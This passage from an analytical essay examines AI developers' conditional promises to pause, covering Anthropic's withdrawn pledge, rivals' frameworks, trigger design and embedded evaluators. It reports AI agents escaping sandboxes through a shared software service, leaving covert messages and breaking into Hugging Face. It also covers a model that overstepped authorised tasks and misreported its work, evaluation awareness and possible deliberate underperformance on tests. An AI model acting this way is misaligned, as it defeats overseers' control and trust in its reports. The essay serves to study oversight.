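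The critics also said that people had relied on the promise. Researchers may have joined Anthropic because of it, and policymakers may have thought they had more time to act. Nobody seems to have counted these people or asked what they would have done otherwise. But the objection doesn't depend on there being many of them, because someone who took a job relying on the promise can't get those years back when the company withdraws it.

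Their most general objection was that a promise its maker can rewrite at will isn't a commitment. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, without advance notice. These steps prevent one executive from dropping a promise on impulse, but they don't stop leaders who agree on the change.

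Anthropic could have required a long notice period, or the trust's consent, before it removed the duty to pause. Defenders can reply that a policy written in 2023 had to be revisable, but Anthropic could still have updated its tests and thresholds under either rule.

It is also unclear whether the circumstances Anthropic had warned about had arrived. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that careless rivals had not yet overtaken a developer that paused, but that this looked likely enough to prepare for. So it withdrew the promise because of what it expected to happen. A time-inconsistent company would do this as a trigger got closer and it stood to lose more by pausing. But a company that had learned its rule was badly designed might do the same at the same moment. The RSP's history isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, or whether Anthropic would have paused if the trigger had fired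 while the promise was still in force.

The dispute continued after February. In November 2026, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). The organisers cited the dropped commitments and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on self-improving AI. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in the preceding months.

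These events suggest that Anthropic has lost some of the trust its promise had earned. It is hard to say how much of this loss is due to the promise, because many critics were more worried about how fast the company was automating its research. The loss didn't prevent the largest public offering on record.

### How other developers worded their promises

Like Anthropic, OpenAI tied its promises to its rivals' conduct. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it promised to halt further development at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it could relax its requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, it would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

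Google DeepMind wrote in its first safety framework, in May 2024, that it would put deployment or development on hold, or introduce additional procedures, if a model reached a warning threshold before the protections were ready. The company could therefore keep this promise without pausing, by introducing additional procedures instead. In February 2025 it added that its use of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

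Meta's February 2025 framework contained a blunter instruction to stop development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" is an escape clause, because the promise would lapse once a rival's model could help with the same attack, even though the danger would then be more widespread.

In August 2025 xAI promised to shut down a system temporarily if keeping it running would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. The promise covers the danger of running an existing model but doesn't limit the training of a stronger one.

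When Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge in 2026, at least two of its main competitors had already made their promises conditional on what others did. This supports Anthropic's complaint that it was bound more tightly than its rivals. It also means the industry lost one of the few promises that would still have applied if a competitor was careless.

### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

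Companies sometimes hold back without having publicly promised to. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October.

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, and these faults matter most in that kind of work.

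Leaders with discretion can therefore give up a planned product when a test turns out badly. Judgement also had an advantage here over a fixed capability threshold, because GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was its behaviour, which a rule based only on capability could have missed. OpenAI compared the new model with the old one, a standard that is easy to understand and doesn't require estimating the chance of catastrophe. But under that standard, a company could release a series of models that are each no worse than the last, even if all of them are too dangerous.

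The decision was also easier than a pause in training would have been. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, as Gangwar noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), so its customers already had new products. The company released a later model in November. It gave up one product and perhaps a month or two, and kept whatever it had learned from training the model. Its restraint is weak evidence of whether its leaders would accept a delay long enough for a rival to overtake them.

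*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei defended Anthropic's record by pointing out that it had held back Claude Mythos for four months. He also said that it had turned away companies under Chinese control. Four months is a long time in this market, and much longer than OpenAI's halt in August. But Anthropic could keep using Mythos internally while customers could not, so the delay reduced its revenue more than it slowed its research.

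The public also hears about cases like these selectively, because a company has good reason to announce that it rejected a model for safety reasons but little reason to announce that its leaders saw a worrying result and went ahead. Outsiders would need to know about both kinds of decision to estimate how biased a company's leaders are. A published rule helps a little, because outsiders then know what to look for when a company does not stop.

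### What Anthropic did without a promise

Nine months after it withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, although no published trigger required it to. Amodei said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as Ortutay reported.

The delay was one of several voluntary steps. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan. The transfers may matter more than the six-week delay, since they slow work on capabilities and speed up work on safety. They are also harder to reverse than the delay, though nothing prevents Anthropic from moving people back.

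Much of the other work concerned security. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also set up highly restricted computing clusters, where it can train and run sensitive models with less risk of theft. The number of fixes is impressive, but we can infer little from it about how secure the company now is without knowing how serious the flaws were and how many remain.

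Anthropic is also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, and cleaning the data and practice tasks its models learn from, to improve their alignment. It plans to assess the risks of training runs for internal models, not only those of models it sells. Together with the 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research, this is meant to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement.

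Anthropic did not stop its smaller research projects. In a footnote, Amodei wrote that these would let it make up "some (but far from all) of the delay", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). So the company expects the next model to be less than six weeks late.

A supporter of discretion could cite this episode. Under the old rule, Anthropic would have had to stop only if its protections had fallen behind a defined level of danger. Its leaders acted earlier, and chose measures suited to what they now know about their models. They did so within weeks of the stock offering, when one might have expected the most pressure to continue. The shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Perhaps investors don't always punish restraint, although a delay this short may have mattered less to them than other news about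 the company.

But the 2023 promise was meant for cases in which the leaders would rather continue, and this time they wanted to pause. The pause therefore doesn't show what the company would do if they wanted to continue. Public criticism may also have played a part, since the announcement came less than two weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement. If so, the pause was partly a response to people who still remembered the promise, and not solely a result of the company's discretion.

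Amodei hopes to formalise the voluntary steps over time, but for now they have no triggers and no agreed end. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it hasn't published what would satisfy it, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether it resumed too soon.

Amodei wants the law to be much closer to the original RSP. He proposes letting government block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This is consistent with Karnofsky's defence of version 3.0, that the old rule failed because it bound only one company. It also means that Anthropic's chief executive thinks such a rule can be written, and that leaders' judgement shouldn't be the last safeguard. Anthropic plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15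 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It may already have started training the model it delayed by then.

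## Which trigger conditions would make a commitment sound?

A complete promise to pause specifies in advance who will measure what, which result triggers the pause, what then stops, what ends the pause, and the longest it can last. By contrast, Anthropic has published no condition for ending its current delay.

The table shows how three arrangements handle these points. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a rule for employees who receive a severe alert from the software that monitors its models. Anthropic's 14-day wait limits the use of a new model for research. The AI Futures Project proposes a legal cap on the risk each company may run.

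| | OpenAI's rule for severe alerts | Anthropic's 14-day wait | The AI Futures Project's cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | Signs of misbehaviour in a model's actions and reasoning | Time since the end of training | Estimated risk of an existential catastrophe |
| Who measures | OpenAI's software and staff | Anthropic | Outside assessors |
| What sets off the pause | Staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | A new model "advances the frontier" | The estimate exceeds a limit, such as 1 percent a month |
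| What stops | The activity that caused the alert | Use of the model to make later models more capable | Whatever keeps the company above the limit |
| What ends the pause | Approval to restart | 14 days pass | The estimate falls below the limit |
| Longest duration | Not specified | 14 days | Not specified |

OpenAI's rule covers a single activity rather than the whole company, but any trigger could copy its requirement that staff stop if they are unsure. The other two rules don't adequately settle when a pause should end. The cap could stop a company for years, while Anthropic's wait would end on day 14 even if somebody found something alarming on day 13.

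### Capability thresholds and missing safeguards

A capability threshold triggers a pause when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended networks without help. The company can then act before anybody gets hurt. But a model doesn't lose its capabilities, so a threshold alone gives no reason to end the pause. Developers have therefore usually paired thresholds with required safeguards, as Anthropic did in 2023, so that the pause ends when the safeguards are ready.

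OpenAI did something like this in August 2026. On 7 August it determined that its Astra models might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and it required its strictest security for all work involving them. According to OpenAI, many tasks stayed paused until staff had moved them to better-protected systems, giving safety research high priority. Each task could restart as soon as it met the standard. Axios reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, praised this approach and argued that pacing means giving labs "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety bar rather than imposing a fixed delay.

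Setting a bar for the model itself is harder. Engineers can check whether a computer is cut off from the internet, but they have no such check for whether a powerful model would turn against its developer. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. If that is right, a pause that ends only with such a case might never end, and the company would face growing pressure to accept a weak case. Westover expects companies to continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". A narrower standard, such as whether the model can escape from its test environment when told to try, covers fewer dangers but is much easier to check.

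A threshold also needs a safety margin, because capability keeps rising between tests. Suppose that models become dangerous at 100 points on some scale. They gain 4 points a month, the company tests every three months, and the results take another month. Better tools and prompts could later add 5 points to the same model. Capability could therefore rise by 12 + 4 + 5, or 21 points, before the company reacts, so the threshold should be set at 79.

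If progress doubles to 8 points a month, the alarm should go off at 63. So a margin that was adequate when the company made its promise can later become too small, which is likely if AI speeds up AI research. A company can guard against this by defining the margin in months of progress instead of points, or by testing more often as progress accelerates.

### How much an alarm should count

A wide margin also means pausing for some models that turn out to be harmless. The number of such pauses worth accepting depends on how good the test is and how great the danger is.

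Suppose that 5 percent of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe models. Only 45 of the 140 flagged models are dangerous, so a flagged model has a 32 percent chance of being dangerous.

A 32 percent chance that the model is dangerous may still be enough to justify a pause. If a pause averts half of the expected loss, then pausing after an alarm saves an expected 0.5 × 0.32, or about 16 percent, of the loss from a catastrophe. The pause is worthwhile if that loss is more than about six times the cost of the pause. The next table repeats the calculation for a model that passes the test, and for a worse test that catches only 45 percent of dangerous models because half of the otherwise detectable ones fool it. All the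 figures are illustrative.

| Result | Chance of danger, good test | Pause if the loss exceeds its cost by | Chance of danger, worse test | Pause if the loss exceeds its cost by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not yet tested | 5% | 40 times | 5% | 40 times |
| Alarm | 32% | 6 times | 19% | 10 times |
| Pass | 0.6% | 344 times | 3.1% | 64 times |

Suppose a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the pause. With the good test, the company should pause after an alarm and carry on after a pass. With the worse test, it should pause whatever the result, so a promise to pause only after an alarm would be too weak, even if the company kept it.

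Each false alarm makes staff and investors less willing to stop the next time, and a company that puts ten safe models through the good test has a 65 percent chance of at least one. If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent, a second alarm raises the chance of danger from 32 to 81 percent, while a pass brings it back to 5 percent. The first alarm could therefore trigger a pause of a week or two, and only a second alarm a longer one. If both tests tend to make the same mistakes, though, the second adds much less than these figures suggest.

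One such blind spot is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test gives little evidence of how it will behave otherwise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives figures for one recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internals during automated tests of its behaviour. In 43 percent of the transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. For three earlier models, the share was between 32 and 36 percent.

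That doesn't mean the model hid dangerous behaviour 43 percent of the time. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed what the model did. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether they have the good test in the table or the worse one. The British AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from the institute's own tests that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. So a trigger that was reliable when a company wrote it may become less reliable with each new model, and the company should promise to treat an uninformative test as a failed one.

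### A ceiling on estimated risk

A company could instead promise to stop whenever its estimated risk exceeds a fixed level. The AI Futures Project uses 1 percent a month as an example. It gets this figure by taking the 40 percent risk that might remain under good regulation and dividing it across three companies and 18 months.

The length of the period matters as much as the monthly figure. If three companies each ran exactly at the cap for 18 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 42 percent. If the slowdown stretched development to 30 months, it would be about 60 percent. A company that promises a monthly ceiling should therefore also promise a limit on the total. Otherwise it could keep its promise and still increase the total risk by taking longer.

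Under the project's proposal, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for the coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The project admits that this relies on accurate assessors who can withstand pressure from the companies. Even a year without catastrophe would be weak evidence that the assessors were accurate, because the chance of such a year is 89 percent if the true risk is 1 percent a month and still 54 percent if it is 5 percent a month.

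The assessors would also have to agree on what they are estimating. According to the project, a takeover could happen in stages, and a late sign, such as a billion deaths, would come after governments had lost the power to intervene. An early sign, such as a chief executive being unable to shut down the company's own data centre, is more useful but more open to dispute.

### Promising low risk and a short delay

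A company can stay under a risk ceiling and meet a deadline only if safety research is productive enough. Gan calculates how productive it has to be in the 18-month takeoff scenario. Under the deadline, no stage of development can arrive more than 12 months late, so the takeoff can last at most 30 months. The ceiling is a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies.

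Without safety research, the final model would carry a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge has to halve this hazard about 5.84 times to bring it down to the ceiling. Even with all its compute on safety research, the lab needs 2.94 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total. That fits within 30 months as long as the research is at least 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes. Doubling the ceiling would remove only one halving, or about three months.

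In practice the research has to be more productive than that, because the lab also needs compute to develop the model. In Gan's solution, the lab does only safety research for the first 12 months, then repeats its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as much compute, so it needs only an eighth of it for capability research and can spend the rest on safety. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent instead of 75 percent, but customers get nothing for two and a half years.

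A lone developer has a much harder task, because the 12 months are an estimate of how long China would take to catch up, and American rivals would need far less. If a company can delay by only three months, Gan's formula requires safety research to be at least 17.2/21, or 0.82 times, as productive as assumed. The schedule that starts with safety research would require it to be 1.11 times as productive, so that schedule would fail even if Gan's productivity estimate were exactly right.

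The conflict doesn't depend on the scenario's exact figures. A company that says it will pause until its models are safe, and also that it won't fall behind, is promising that safety research will work quickly. A developer pausing alone can't know that it will. When it sets a maximum length for the pause, it is also deciding how much danger it will accept if the research hasn't succeeded by then, and it should say so in the promise.

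### A serious incident

An incident is easier to recognise than a level of risk. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows how much depends on which incident counts.

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. It ran the models' agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and many weren't allowed to use the internet or communicate with one another. But they shared a service for installing software, and they learned to leave messages for one another in it and then to reach the internet through it. OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage in early July and resumed its cybersecurity tests, but within days the agents had restored their message board, which they used to coordinate the break-in.

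The table lists events that could have triggered a pause.

| Event | Date | Days before the break-in on 11 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent leaves the first message for others | 12 May | 60 |
| An agent reaches the internet without permission | 26 May | 46 |
| Agents gain administrator access to the shared service | 26 June | 15 |
| OpenAI opens a security incident after the outage | 5 July | 6 |
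| OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | 20 July | 9 days after |

A promise to pause when a model reaches the internet without permission could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, since an OpenAI team saw instances of this in late May. Pausing only after another company had been harmed would have been too late. But the people who handled the July outage didn't know what the messages meant. An early trigger is useful only if whoever sees the event must report it to someone with the authority to stop the work. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

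Early triggers also go off more often, so how much a company pauses should depend on what happened. It might stop one training run after a single unauthorised message, but if a model escaped to the internet, the company might stop all runs of similar models until it had found the cause.

Investigators need independence too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the incident with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI. Redwood's summary of their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), reports that the investigation covered 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI had chosen. OpenAI published the earlier events itself, so it doesn't seem to have been hiding them. Still, a company that sets the scope of an inquiry can exclude events that would trigger a pause. According to The Decoder, METR wants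 companies to log all such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated more deeply.

Anthropic had incidents of its own that summer, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, Nolan (2026) reported at the start of September in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI was therefore less alone in pausing than it had seemed in August. Both companies stopped after their own models misbehaved, though no published rule required it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

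An incident trigger can't protect anyone if the first serious incident is the catastrophe. It can also discourage testing, because a company that never gives its models a chance to misbehave will have fewer incidents. Westover raises this concern about rules that stop development when a model looks dangerous. A company can reduce this problem by pausing only when a model escapes a test environment, not for what it does inside one.

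### A fixed wait before a model helps to build the next

A fixed wait applies to every model that is significantly more capable, so it avoids arguments about danger. Amodei's proposal, which Lifland quotes, would set a legal wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. Anthropic may also extend its own 14-day wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

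Requiring a wait for each new model delays AI progress by more than the length of one wait, because each model arrives later and so starts helping to build the next one later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

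Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow to 85. That objection is fair if the company only waits. But a wait can also allow a better trigger, because evaluators can use those weeks to test the model before it has any influence on its successor, and the company could promise not to end the wait until they have finished.

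Anthropic's version doesn't include that promise, and its wording leaves room for interpretation. The wait covers models that advance "the frontier of capabilities", so somebody has to decide whether a small improvement counts. It starts "after training", although a company can keep training a model in stages for months. It also prohibits only research "aimed at" improving capabilities, which would allow safety research that happens to improve them. An outside evaluator could settle these questions, but if Anthropic settles them itself, it could shorten the wait without breaking the commitment.

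### An escape clause for reckless rivals

A trigger can work as intended and still make the world less safe if a much more careless company takes the lead. In his earlier work on if-then commitments, Holden Karnofsky worried that responsible developers would keep their promises while irresponsible ones rushed ahead. He suggested a developer could reserve the right to abandon its commitments if someone who wasn't following them was "close to building more capable models than ours". METR has suggested more detailed language for such a clause.

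Karnofsky's short version is very broad. The other developer could be anyone in the world. "Close" isn't quantified, and leading companies are nearly always close to one another. The clause also releases the developer from all its commitments, including those unrelated to its rivals, such as protecting its models against theft.

Suppose a developer has five rivals, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of being close behind without similar commitments when the trigger fires. There is then an 83 percent chance that at least one is, so the promise would bind the developer only about one time in six. It would also lapse during a close race, when the temptation to continue is strongest.

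A rival's closeness doesn't by itself justify releasing a developer from its commitment. In the first break-even example, rivals carry a 20 percent risk, and a developer whose own risk is above 13.6 percent still makes the world safer by pausing alone. A sound escape clause would therefore require evidence, from someone other than the developer, that the rival is much less careful. OpenAI's 2025 clause partly met this standard by requiring the company to stay more protective than the rival, but it let OpenAI judge whether it was doing so.

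The clause should also release the developer from its commitment only as far as the rival's progress justifies. If a careless rival has trained a stronger model, the developer may have a reason to resume training up to the same level, but not to go further or to run a badly controlled model internally. As with other escape clauses, the developer should have to give something up to use it.

### Pausing if rivals pause

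A promise to match others adds a reason to stop instead of removing one, but its conditions can be so demanding that it never takes effect.

At Davos in January 2026, for example, Hassabis made his support for a pause depend on every other big AI company being willing, which gives the least willing one a veto. Amodei's doubt about enforcement sets a higher bar, because willingness isn't enough if nobody can check for breaches and punish them. Neither said what he would do if two or three rivals stopped and one didn't.

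If each of four companies will pause only after the other three have, none ever will. Suppose instead that company A will pause by itself, B will pause after one other company has, C after two and D after three. When A pauses, B follows, then C, then D. But if B also waits for two others, only A pauses, so a slightly stricter condition at one company can cut the number that pause from four to one. A company that wants to start such a chain should state how many rivals must pause first, and which ones, instead of requiring all of them to.

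The companies could also avoid the problem of who goes first by each signing a pledge to pause on a fixed date if three others sign it too. No company would then have to stop before the others had committed, though each would still have to trust the others to stop on the day.

Matching protections is easier than matching pauses, and Anthropic's current promises cover only protections. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping training while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). That explains why the company wouldn't pause first, but it could hold Kaplan's view and still promise to match a verified pause by its closest rivals.

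### A trigger written out, and two hard cases

A lone developer could combine several of these conditions in one promise. The numbers here are illustrative.

> Every month, outside evaluators with the same access as our employees will test each advanced model we are training, including those we don't plan to release, by telling it to break out of its test environment. We will pause if a model gets out, in a test or at any other time, or if the evaluators can't confirm that our safeguards would contain a model with two more months of progress. During a pause, we will stop training that model and any stronger one, and stop using it for research. We may serve customers with older models and study the paused model in isolation. The pause ends when the evaluators confirm that our safeguards have withstood 30 days of attempts to escape. After 90 days, we may resume training without this confirmation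 if we first publish the evaluators' report, but we will not use the model for research until they give it. If the evaluators confirm that a rival has a more capable model with weaker safeguards, we may resume training early, but only up to that rival's level.

This trigger uses a capability test, a safeguard standard and an incident. When keeping risk low conflicts with keeping the delay short, safety always takes priority for internal use, but the time limit takes priority for training after 90 days. People who think that training itself is too dangerous will find 90 days too short, but they can see from the text exactly what risk the company is accepting.

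Suppose a model fails every attempt to escape, but the evaluators find signs that it knew about the test, so it may have failed on purpose. The AI Futures Project thinks extra training on the tested task would probably expose a company that made its model underperform, and evaluators could try the same here. They could also have other models and human experts attack the safeguards, so that their verdict didn't depend on one model's cooperation. If they still couldn't tell whether the model could escape, they would withhold their confirmation and the pause would begin. This trigger wouldn't catch a model that stayed in its sandbox but quietly sabotaged the research it later helped with, so the company would need a separate test for that.

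In a harder case, the trigger fires while a careless rival is a few weeks behind and training in secret. The escape clause doesn't apply because the evaluators can't confirm the rival's training. If the company waits the full 90 days, the outcome could resemble the first break-even example, where an unmatched pause raises the total risk from 15 to 16.8 percent. If the evaluators get evidence after a month, the company might lose only a little ground while still becoming somewhat safer. In the earlier example of a short pause, that combination lowered the total risk to 14.6 percent.

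The value of the clause therefore depends on how quickly someone can find out what the rival has built. If the same evaluators also worked inside the rival company, they could find out within days and would need to disclose only whether its model was more capable and less well protected.

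## Why are conditional promises to pause hard to believe, and what makes them believable?

A developer can promise to pause years before anything triggers the promise. Until then, researchers, regulators and rivals have to guess whether it would keep the promise, and time inconsistency gives them good reason to doubt that it would. This doubt has several sources, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

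### What outsiders learn from years without a pause

A developer that promised to pause and never has may have had no reason to, or may never have meant to. Suppose outsiders start with even odds that the developer is sincere. In any year, a sincere developer has a 10 percent chance of finding a reason to pause, while an insincere one never pauses. A sincere developer then has a 0.9³, or 73 percent, chance of going three years without a pause. After three quiet years, the chance that this developer is sincere is

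0.5 × 0.729 / (0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.42

Outsiders should therefore lower their confidence from 50 percent to 42 percent, and to 26 percent after ten quiet years. These and all other unsourced figures in this section are illustrative.

The less likely the reason to pause is to arise, the less the absence of a pause tells outsiders about whether a developer's promise is sincere. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he currently believes the opposite. If a sincere Anthropic had only a 1 percent chance each year of changing its mind, an outsider who began 50 percent confident that it was sincere would still be 49 percent confident after three years without a pause.

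If outsiders can observe the trigger, they have no reason to lose confidence before it fires, and they know at once if it fires and the company carries on.

A company can also build trust by making smaller promises that it must act on more often. OpenAI's rule that staff must stop an activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes could help in this way if the company published every case. Suppose a sincere company keeps every small promise and an insincere one keeps 70 percent of them. After five kept promises, confidence that the company is sincere rises from 50 to 86 percent. But an insincere company may keep its small promises so that people will believe its promise to pause. If it keeps 95 percent of them, the same record raises confidence only to 56 percent.

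David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, which would be a quicker test. If they didn't, he wrote in the post that Berkowitz quotes, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation to suit themselves.

Refusing the dare to slow down alone is only weak evidence that a company is insincere, because a sincere company might refuse if it thinks a lone slowdown would help careless rivals. Suppose an observer is 50 percent confident that a company is sincere, and that a sincere company has a 30 percent chance of accepting the dare and an insincere one a 10 percent chance. A refusal would lower the observer's confidence to 44 percent, while an acceptance would raise it to 75 percent.

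Anthropic later delayed a training run unilaterally. Sacks had suggested that the talk of pacing might be an election-season trick, but the delay came after the midterms, when it could no longer win anyone votes. However, the delay was short enough that a company that never intended to accept a long pause could have made it too.

### Paying now and paying later

In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon described two ways states can make their threats believable, which he called sinking costs and tying hands. A company that promises to pause sinks costs when it gives something up now, whatever happens later. It ties its hands when it arranges to lose something later if it breaks its promise.

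OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 is an example of a sacrifice made now. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. The sacrifice was real but perhaps not large, because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

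A sacrifice like this is evidence of what the leaders care about if leaders who cared less would not have made it. But it doesn't make a later pause any cheaper. If leaders gave up a billion dollars last year and pausing now would cost them ten billion, they still avoid the full ten billion loss by carrying on. Staying private does have a lasting effect, because OpenAI won't have public shareholders who could object to a pause.

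Sacrifices a company makes now are therefore most useful to people trying to judge its character. What the company would lose by breaking its promise is a better guide for anyone who expects its leadership to change or the temptation to grow much larger.

### Who decides that the trigger has fired

A company that decides for itself whether the condition for a pause has been met can keep its promise and never pause. Even careful readers of the same evidence can differ. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

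Neither side was necessarily dishonest. Evidence near a threshold is usually ambiguous, and a company with a stake in whether the threshold has been crossed can settle every doubt in its own favour without noticing.

#### Evaluators inside the company

One remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with roughly an employee's access. In his September essay Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. In October Anthropic let in a team of six from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have desks, company equipment and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto the publication of their findings, but it can require them to remove information in certain sensitive categories, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

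An embedded team can watch a model develop during training and talk to the people who would know if a condition for pausing had been met. This is a big change from working with documents the company has selected. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the evaluators had five passages that the public version left out and answers to more than two dozen questions.

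It also matters who listens to warnings inside a company. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Employees may lose their jobs for publishing such a warning, but an evaluator who hears it can publish it.

The public still sees much less than the evaluators do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, since publishing the evidence might make the race worse, but readers then have to trust METR's conclusions instead of checking them.

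Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding through intermediaries to investors in Anthropic, but has no proof that anyone intended the money to reach METR. Above all, Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR whenever it likes.

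METR's review, published seven weeks later, is some evidence against the harshest version of this criticism, because it publicly contradicted Anthropic on an important question. But the criticism is still right about power, since METR can say that a trigger has probably been met but can't make anyone stop.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replies that banks have those supervisors because the government requires it and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. Without that, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. He also asks who will pay the evaluators, and says that if they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic staff beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there.

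#### Choosing and paying the judge

Anthropic has also hired a commercial evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That could provide the staff METR lacks. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent of the company they evaluate and not to hold its shares. Accenture may hesitate to report that Anthropic should stop work while it is building a billion-dollar business with the company.

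A company that chooses who judges whether it has crossed a threshold can choose a lenient judge. Suppose three firms would each recognise a crossed threshold 80 percent of the time, independently of one another. If somebody else assigns one of them, the chance that it reports the crossing is 80 percent. If the company can find out what all three would conclude and hire one that wouldn't report it, the chance falls to 0.8³, or 51 percent, because all three would have to recognise the crossing.

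Anthropic has proposed a legal remedy for this. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a public system would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, and evaluators could have no financial ties to the companies they assess. The proposal would also protect whistleblowers and impose civil penalties on companies for false statements. Anthropic admits that there are not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, nor a settled way to fund them. It has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could help with funding, access and independence.

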